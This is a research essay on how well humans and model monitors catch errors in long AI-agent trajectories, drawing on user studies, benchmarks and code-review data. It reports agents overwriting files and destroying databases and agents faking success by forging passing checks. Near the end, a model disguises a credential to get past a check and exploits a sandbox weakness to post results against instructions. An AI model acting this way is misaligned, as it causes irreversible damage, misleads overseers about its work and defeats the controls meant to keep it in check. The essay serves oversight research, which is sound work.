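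Even in the ten-step repair of the *requests* library, some critiques are much harder to check than others. If a critic objects that the agent never saw its test fail on the old code, a judge can confirm this by reading the ten steps in order. If the critic objects that the agent overlooked the library's helper function, the judge needs the listing from step 2, which only the full record contains. If the critic claims that the test would have passed even without the fix, reading the record isn't enough. Someone has to run the old code against the same website, which may have changed since.

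Tools that verify quotations offer less protection with agent transcripts. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a verified quotation was certain to come from the story, which was the final authority on its own events. A tool could also confirm that an agent's transcript contains the words "all tests passed". But unless those words come from a trustworthy log of the tests, the match doesn't prove that the tests passed.

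Claims about what is missing are difficult in another way, because a judge working alone has to read the entire run to check, for example, that an agent never made a backup before deleting a directory. Debate could greatly reduce this reading, because an opponent who disagrees only has to cite the step where the agent made the backup, and the judge only has to read that step. This is probably the best argument for using debate on long trajectories. It works only if the record is complete and the opponent can find the step. The judge also has to understand what the step shows, which the judges of the logic puzzles often failed to do.

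Longer runs also produce more false alarms. Suppose a critic reports a nonexistent problem in 2% of the items it reviews. This is a minor nuisance on single answers. But if the critic comments on each step of a 200-step run, it will raise four false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. If each takes five minutes to dismiss, a reviewer would spend 20 minutes per run on them, or more than 300 hours on a thousand runs. Critics could avoid this by commenting only on whole runs, but then they would have to identify which steps matter.

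*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often do better with less information, and proposes that one monitor extract the relevant parts of a trajectory for another to score. This could bring distant steps together if the first monitor recognises which ones are related. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* gives more reason for optimism about weak monitors than *No One Monitor Fits All*. It reports that a better arrangement of monitors lets weaker models oversee stronger agents, and that human review improves detection when people see only the cases monitors have already flagged.

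Critiques and debate both reduce how much a judge has to read, which is most of the problem if Shlegeris is right that the difficulty is the amount of material. But they can't supply a file that the transcript leaves out. For missing evidence like this, the judge needs access to the environment, such as a saved copy of the machine where they can open the file or rerun a test.

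## What people catch when they review an agent's work

Most people who oversee agents today have neither a critic nor a debate to help them. They get a list of the agent's steps, perhaps some screenshots, and a result to accept or reject. Few researchers have measured how many errors people catch this way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 participants. All the participants worked at a large technology company and knew something about agents, so they may have been better reviewers than most users.

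### Small errors in everyday tasks

The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It shows its plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent needs their approval before it does anything irreversible.

Participants in the opening study ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, save every tuna appetizer recipe from a cooking website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could correct the agent and try again, but the result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

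The errors were small but changed the result. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added but the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if something seemed off. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway.

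The correct answer was also sometimes unclear. Aquarium prices varied by day, and Washington residents paid less. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere, because claiming residency required ticking a box. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they lived in Washington. Only two participants noticed the residency assumption at the aquarium. The researchers counted such default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard would have produced more errors.

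### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants found the log long and repetitive. The researchers therefore made three kinds of summary by hand and tested them on finished runs. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The full log stayed available in every case.

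When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the Flowchart, 52% with the Citation summary and 65% with the Specification. Each design had its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the Specification, spending almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they might have done it the same way. A flowchart shows a sensible plan well, but an agent can visit the right pages in the right order and still misread one. Other participants were reassured simply by seeing evidence on the screen. Yet participants also struggled when a summary left out the process, and they went back to the full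 log more often when using the Specification.

### A better display and the same missed errors

The final study tested a new display that kept the log and added the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with the existing one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

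| Measure | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

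I calculated the counts in the table from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Overall accuracy rose by two verdicts out of 48 because people rejected two fewer correct answers. With either display, people approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers. This false approval rate of 46% is close to the 41% and 47% for Wen and colleagues' timed raters before the model's training, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

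The new display made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. With the existing display, they were about equally confident whether they had caught an error or missed it, but with the new one they were more confident when they had missed it. A manager who double-checked only the least confident verdicts would have tended to overlook those missed errors. The researchers suspect that the green ticks caused this misplaced confidence. The ticks marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it wasn't, so the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form.

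Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement or harm. The time saved on caught errors could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence on missed errors only just exceeds what chance would explain. Many participants repeated parts of the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so real users may miss more errors.

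Better displays of the agent's actions also can't show what it failed to do. In most of the failed recipe runs, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A participant in the final study said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

### Selecting decisions and linking them to evidence

Another approach is to have a model pick out the decisions that a person should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for consequential decisions, meaning choices that affect the goal, the constraints or how the user should interpret the result. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset changes which population the analysis describes. This may be reasonable, but the user would probably want to know.

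Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, reorganises a transcript before a monitor reads it:

1. A program splits the transcript into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph of the agent's replies is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every piece keeps an identifier and its original location.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each made up of a demand, the agent's actions and its response.
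3. It groups related behaviours by task, records explicit links between the groups, and separates the current task from earlier ones.
4. The monitor reads the result, names the decisions the user should verify and cites the evidence for each.

The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so the monitor alone judges which decisions are consequential. A similar procedure organises finished code.

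Sun and colleagues tested this on AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 software tasks. In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specified. In SilentSwap, they changed each codebase in five ways that contradicted its document but still passed the existing tests, such as replacing exact matching with a looser comparison when scoring answers. FeedbackTrace, the only set with agent transcripts, used real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor read the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it.

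The method helped only slightly on transcripts. Averaged over eight models, monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about 51% of FeedbackTrace sessions when reading the original transcript and 56% with the graph. The best result was 61%. For the three models whose results were also broken down by session length, the rate without the graph fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third, where the graph added 11 points.

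With the graph, monitors' average score for locating the changed code on SilentSwap rose from 0.41 to 0.56, but their score for explaining the change rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. A reviewer who receives the right lines of code may still have to work out the problem alone.

FeedbackTrace's targets are decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so it also leaves out any the user never noticed, like the residency assumption at the aquarium. More importantly, the benchmark tests monitors rather than people. Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks adapted from known problems. In one, samples derived from the validation data had leaked into training and produced an apparent gain. Codex disclosed the key issue in all five cases with the added review and in none without it. These cases show that the method can bring a hidden decision to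 a user's attention, but not how often it would, or whether users would then judge the decision correctly.

Others have proposed similar tools for people who evaluate agents. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposed Automated Information Triage. Experts would first define what an evaluation is meant to establish and what counts as progress. Software and model judges would then scan the transcripts and write a short account of each run, with key decision points linked to their sources. The abstract gives no results and leaves open whether the signals are valid and when helping reviewers becomes judging for them. *Transect* (2026) describes another such tool and acknowledges that testing its validity requires comparing its output with experts' independent annotations.

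### Twice the output with less human review

These experiments leave out the pressure of a growing workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. The study covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

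Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The main estimate of its effect, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, was 1.46-fold. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

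The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, while approvals without comment stayed at about 50%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. Because there were also many more pull requests, the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

Yet the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These figures alone don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

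The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it also rises when reviewers become more lenient and merge bad changes. Revert rates are better evidence, but a revert happens only when somebody notices a defect and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. For example, if 2% of changes have a serious defect and staff notice and revert half of these, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% have a serious defect and staff notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed defect rises from 1% to 3%.

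He and colleagues also caution that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that a revert rate is a poor measure of security incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at April 2026 usage levels, faster than pull requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

Some of the results count against a collapse in quality. After merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely, by almost the same margin, to submit a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so although the whole company was reviewing less, reviewers weren't ignoring AI code in particular. Specialists could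 settle whether quality fell by closely inspecting random samples of changes from before and after the mandate.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in public code from 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests 8.1 percentage points less often than other pull requests. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on whether they used AI.

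### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The company's reviewers had too much to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that, more fundamentally, using agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them. As they do less of the underlying work, they lose the ability to recognise mistakes. Developers may then treat their careless approvals as a sign of success and train agents to produce plans that are easy to approve, which makes people even more careless.

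This position paper reports no new experiment. It supports each part of its argument with other people's research, and the quality of that support varies.

The evidence for inattention is the most direct, and other recent work adds to it. Of the 16 agent users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, while 13 clicked "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 80 of the 290 problem reports it analyses partly to users who had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them also among the 80, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run *setup.py* looks routine, but approving it means approving all the code in the file. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem, because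 even an alert user couldn't judge that request without opening the file.

These figures show that many people pay little attention, but they don't show that attention declines the longer people oversee agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, though an agent that runs longer without asking for approval also gives them more chances to interrupt.

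On the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of automation research, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of automated systems lose the skills they would need if the system failed. They also cite studies of people using AI for other work, including an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Expecting something similar in people who oversee agents is reasonable, but it is an inference. A direct test would measure the same reviewers' skills before and after months of overseeing agents.

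The paper describes the training loop as "potential". In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training against fallible judgement produced more convincing errors, which supports one part of the loop, but the experiment didn't involve raters whose judgement was getting worse. Even without the loop, repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't assume that a user who keeps clicking "allow" wants the agent to have more freedom (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026).

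Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. One of their proposals would help test whether people adapt. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether reviewers catch them. If the catch rate fell over several months while the errors stayed equally hard to spot, that would be good evidence that reviewers were getting worse at catching errors.

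### Reviewing only what matters

A common reply is that nobody needs to review every step. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend that companies monitor agents according to risk, with far more scrutiny for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. They point to cybersecurity, where companies learned to sample network traffic instead of recording all of it. Anthropic similarly cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first flagged.

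Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They want agents to ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and to present related actions together. But they doubt this is enough without breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work unaided. Srikumar and Nguyen see a similar difficulty for security analysts, who already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

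How well selective review works depends on both the selector and the reviewer. As a rough illustration, suppose a monitor flags 60% of the decisions that matter, about as many as the best monitors did on FeedbackTrace, and a person then recognises 54% of the bad ones among them, the rate in the display study. Together they catch about 32% of the bad decisions. For a single run, the person would do better by reading everything, which would catch 54%. To match that with selective review, they would have to recognise 90% of the bad decisions the monitor flags. But if a company has time to read only one run in ten, reading those runs in full catches about 5% of the bad decisions across all runs, far fewer than reviewing the flagged decisions from every run would catch. Focusing on a few decisions may also make the person more accurate, though nobody has yet tested that with Sun and colleagues'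 method.

Few products select requests this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that tools that use risk to decide what to ask the user were still confined to research, although Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model decides whether to consult the user, comes close. A company that adopts such a tool could also have people review a small random sample of the decisions the tool doesn't select. Otherwise it would have little idea how many bad decisions the tool misses.

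## Finding the first mistake in 2,518 agent trajectories

A tool that selects steps for people to review has to find where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured how well models do this, and what agents do after a mistake. They analysed 2,518 trajectories, mostly from agents built on 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of these, 1,851 came from tasks in a computer terminal (which they call computer use), 565 from software repairs and 102 from bioinformatics analyses.

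They also built TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps, to test whether models can find the mistakes people marked. The findings about agents' behaviour come from the larger collection, and the models' scores from the benchmark. The paper describes the benchmark as a selection from the collection, yet the benchmark has 600 software runs and the collection only 565.

### What counted as a mistake

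Annotators counted a step as a mistake if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to a decision that changed the state of the task, so reading a file didn't count. The decision had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. It also had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake was the earliest step that met all three conditions. Annotators judged the agent's thought and action, but not the environment's response.

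The two annotators' agreement on whether a run contained a mistake was 0.77, slightly above the 0.73 for where it was.

Rahman and colleagues took the software and terminal runs from existing datasets, including *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), and checked the labels. Unlike most reviewers, the CodeTracer annotators had the reference solution and could use the environment to settle unclear cases. When a run had failed, they started from the failing test and traced the failure back through earlier decisions to its origin. This is easier than reviewing new work, where nobody yet knows whether the run failed. Working backward from a known failure is also in tension with the rule against hindsight.

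Even with help, people seem to find long runs harder to diagnose. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the error responsible for each of 486 failures. Their agreement was 0.91 on tool-use tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on software tasks averaging 120. Length might not explain the whole difference, because code may also be harder to follow.

### What agents did next

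After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake in their written reasoning, and in 72.6% they kept acting without correcting it. Only 13.7% of runs had no recovery, no acknowledgement and no correction. Rahman and colleagues used models to judge whether agents had noticed their mistakes, and describe the findings on recovery and noticing as "directional".

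Agents recovered in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs, and the pooled recovery rate is low mainly because about three-quarters of the runs with a mistake were terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a software agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong even if it missed the problem in its own reasoning, as happened in 76% of cases. Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either domain. Agents usually noticed only after an error message, and caught the mistake unprompted in about one run in seven.

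Agents recover from lesser errors much more often. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful terminal runs. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Agents later repaired 62% of the 331 that weren't a run's critical error. Both groups counted ordinary slips, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted only steps that led away from a solution. A reviewer who flagged every slip would therefore spend much of their time on problems the agent was going to fix.

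Decisive errors tend to come early and stay hidden. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the median decisive error was at step 7. Half the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. The web development would have looked competent to someone reading those steps, and the agent discovered the problem only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

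The end of a run can be just as misleading. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' collection ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of each run and judged whether it was already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the run became unrecoverable, when a warning would have been most useful.

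### Errors that come in clusters

Long runs would contain many mistakes even if each step were independent of the others. With a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' data are far more concentrated than if they were scattered at random, which would give two on average. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in terminal runs. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, about 14 and 11 times as high. Flawed terminal runs contained between seven and eight wrong steps on average.

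Clusters give a reviewer more chances to notice that something is wrong, but make it harder to tell which step started the trouble.

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of runs are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. Even if errors within a run are independent, pooling the runs gives a 43% error rate after a wrong step and 3.6% after a correct one, a twelvefold difference. More than half of the software and terminal runs contained no labelled mistake, so differences between runs probably explain some of the clustering.

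Controlled experiments provide better evidence of a causal effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Limiting how many previous turns the model could see improved performance, but telling it to check its work didn't fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size but absent when models reason at length before answering. However, the task was only to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary. Reasoning may not protect an agent that has misunderstood its environment, because the agent would be reasoning from a false premise.

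### Evidence that nobody used

An agent's record often contains the information needed to correct such a premise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

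Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the fault. Typically, the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one. The sample contained only failed runs, so the study may understate how often agents recover. If agents had removed the fault, the run might well have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

The study's annotator was also a model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of human agreement. They could compare Claude's results with existing human labels in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of the human label in 52 runs. In 37 it chose an earlier step, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it. Reviewers can therefore agree on what happened but still choose different steps as the first mistake.

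The human labels were also flawed. In 25 runs in the underlying dataset, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had given. The human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of these runs. People looking for an agent's mistake may miss a failure with another cause.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 70 of the 95 runs. They didn't rerun the tasks with such a judge, and the TRAVERSE results suggest the estimate is optimistic.

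### Six models look for the first mistake

Each judge in the TRAVERSE test read the task and the complete run, then gave the number of the first wrong step or answered that there was none. The best judge located the first mistake in 26.8% of flawed software runs and 32.3% of flawed terminal runs. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, the best scores rise to 48.7% and 54.2%, so the judges often placed the mistake in roughly the right part of the run. Newer models have since overtaken all six judges.

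| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, terminal | Flawed software runs flagged | Sound software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

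The last column is calculated from Rahman and colleagues' detection scores. It shows why a high catch rate can be misleading. GPT-5.5 caught most of the flawed software runs but also flagged more than half of the sound ones. Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms but missed two-thirds of the flawed runs, which partly explains why it located so few mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judging whether a run failed is much easier than finding where it went wrong. Their results on software and terminal runs don't support this well. They measure detection by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of flawed runs flagged. Because just over half the software runs are flawed, a judge that flagged every one would score 67.5%. Only GPT-5.5 did better, with 69.9%. On terminal runs, flagging everything would score 85.7%, and the best judge scored 88.2%. Detection was clearly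 better than flagging everything only on the bioinformatics runs, where GPT-5.5 scored 80% and flagging everything would score 54%.

The judges also located mistakes more accurately in the bioinformatics runs, which averaged ten steps. GPT-5.5 found the first mistake in 63.2% of the flawed ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the other two domains to longer runs. They say that accuracy also falls with length within each domain, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Length alone doesn't explain the difference between the other two domains, because flawed terminal runs averaged 35 steps and flawed software runs 28, yet most judges did better on the terminal runs.

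Qi and colleagues found a similar drop. With direct prompting, the best model identified the critical error in 52.5% of the 29-step tool-use runs and 17.4% of the 120-step software runs. Again, the runs differed in task as well as length. Mistakes are probably harder to locate in longer runs, but a clean test would compare runs of different lengths on similar tasks.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter runs. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, with an agreement score of 0.77. The neutral label, which covers reasonable exploration that makes little progress, was the hardest for models to recognise. Once an agent made an error, annotators also marked every later step that depended on it as harmful, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but the dataset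 can't be used to measure how often errors spread, because the rule counts every dependent step as harmful.

The best model correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 65.8% of these runs. The figure isn't comparable with TRAVERSE's 26.8% and 32.3% because it includes error-free runs. Within AgentProcessBench, length seemed to matter little. The same model scored 65.2% on research tasks averaging six or seven steps and 63.6% on customer-service conversations averaging 14.

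Fan and colleagues examined two models' errors in detail and found that both tended to approve too many steps, whereas GPT-5.5 flagged too many runs on TRAVERSE. A correction for a judge's bias on one kind of task may therefore not work on another.

### Damage in runs scored as solved

A judge that reliably found the first mistake could still miss harm. The definition of a mistake concerns progress towards solving the task, so destroying something the task doesn't need may not count as one. Rahman and colleagues therefore ran a separate safety audit. They used a keyword search to find suspicious actions, then had a model read the full run and classify each action as safe or unsafe.

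The audit found 65 unsafe actions. All were unnecessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct.

Some of the runs passed their outcome checks. Besides the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment, another killed the process recording its own session, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. Many unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were trying to free resources and keep going, and these actions could do damage even if they weren't deliberate.

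This kind of harm was rare in the collection. Depending on the judge model, between three and 14 solved runs, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2%, contained an irreversible, destructive action. The range is wide because the judges classified actions differently. But even at the lower rate, a company that looked only at outcomes would accept about 26 destructive runs in every 10,000 solved tasks.

Other agents faked success, mostly on open-ended, science-like tasks with no automatic check to expose them. They wrote placeholder solutions, pretended that a run had finished or forged a passing check. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed terminal runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. The benchmark's tests rejected these runs, but when a finished product can't be tested as thoroughly, a reviewer may have only the agent's claim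 that it works.

### A small verifier trained on the labels

Models may still be able to learn to find mistakes, even though large general-purpose models scored poorly. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters that labels each step of a run as correct or incorrect. They first gave Gemini 3 Flash the human labels and had it write an explanation for every step, keeping only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They trained Scout to imitate these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right verdicts on its own. The training data came from 1,904 software and terminal runs.

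The reward had to prevent an easy form of reward hacking. Most steps are correct, so a model could score reasonably well by approving everything. For a run with a mistake, let C be the share of correct steps the verifier labels correct, and W the share of wrong steps it labels wrong. Averaging the two would give 0.5 to a verifier that approved every step. Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead:

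reward = 0.7 × C × W + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

When a run contains a mistake, a verifier that approves every step has W = 0 and also gets the overall verdict wrong, so its reward is 0. A verifier that finds one of three wrong steps and raises no false alarms gets 0.7 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.3, or about 0.53. When a run contains no mistakes, the verifier gets the first part of the reward only if it labels every step as correct.

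Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models, and that it could also locate them in bioinformatics runs, a domain absent from its training. They also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 software tasks, the success rate was 78.0% when Scout chose and 77.4% when Gemini 3 Flash chose, a difference of about three tasks. On the bioinformatics benchmark, Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

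Other results also suggest that this skill can be improved. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, and its accuracy in labelling steps in the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Li and colleagues improved the judge's results without training it, by reorganising each run as a tree that separates steps that only look around from steps that change something. GPT-5's F1 for identifying wrong steps rose from 19% to 48%, and its token use fell by almost half.

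This supports Shlegeris's view that overseeing agents is difficult mainly because of cost. If a small model or a better arrangement of the same record finds more mistakes, the record already contained the evidence and the earlier judges used it badly. A verifier as small as Scout could also read more runs than any staff could.

But 588 of the failed runs, about 43%, had no first mistake to find, because no single step met the definition. At least 500 of these runs, with every step labelled correct, were in the pool from which Rahman and colleagues drew Scout's training data. If the training runs resembled the rest of the pool, Scout learned to approve many failed runs.

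These cases seem to favour the opposing view, that some failures come from the sequence of steps rather than any single step, although Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to each of their 1,184 failed runs on similar terminal tasks. They marked errors in hindsight, while Rahman and colleagues asked whether a step was wrong given the evidence available at the time. A choice that was reasonable when the agent made it can still cause the run to fail. A reviewer watching the run may have no grounds to object to that choice, however long they spend on it, even if an investigator can identify it afterwards.

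Scout's labels also miss much of the harm. Annotators marked more than half of the unsafe actions as correct steps, so a verifier trained to reproduce their labels would learn to approve similar actions. Labelling harm separately could fix this if people can recognise it.

That condition also limits what Scout can show about agents more capable than their reviewers. Its labels came from people who could find the error, some of whom had the reference solution. Scout makes their judgement much cheaper to apply, but there is no evidence that it can find mistakes they would have missed. The bioinformatics result shows some transfer to an unfamiliar subject, but people could check that work too. A harder test would be to train a verifier on labels from non-specialists and have specialists judge whether it finds errors that the non-specialists cannot.

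## Harm spread over steps that each look acceptable

An agent can also do something forbidden through a series of steps that each pass inspection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use of an unreleased model designed to work unattended for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system running the evaluation. An automated check blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the check.

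The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting around the check. OpenAI treats the case as an example of how steps can each look acceptable while together leading to something nobody would approve. It concludes that overseers should ask what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed.

The case supports that conclusion, but it is weak evidence for failures that exist only in the sequence of steps. The check searched for one specific pattern and did not cover the model's explanation. A reviewer who read one of the later steps along with the model's reasoning for it would probably have seen the problem. This kind of review would be much less likely to catch an agent that didn't explain itself.

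### From approving actions to monitoring trajectories

Many safety controls for agents work on one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found this inadequate for the new model, largely because the model often kept trying when it met a restriction. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

In another incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posting its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

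Repeated attempts matter because even a good check sometimes fails. If a check stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 will get through about 63% of the time. A model that learns from each refusal should succeed more often. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argues that developers should respond to repeated attempts to get around a restriction by locking the model out, as they would a person.

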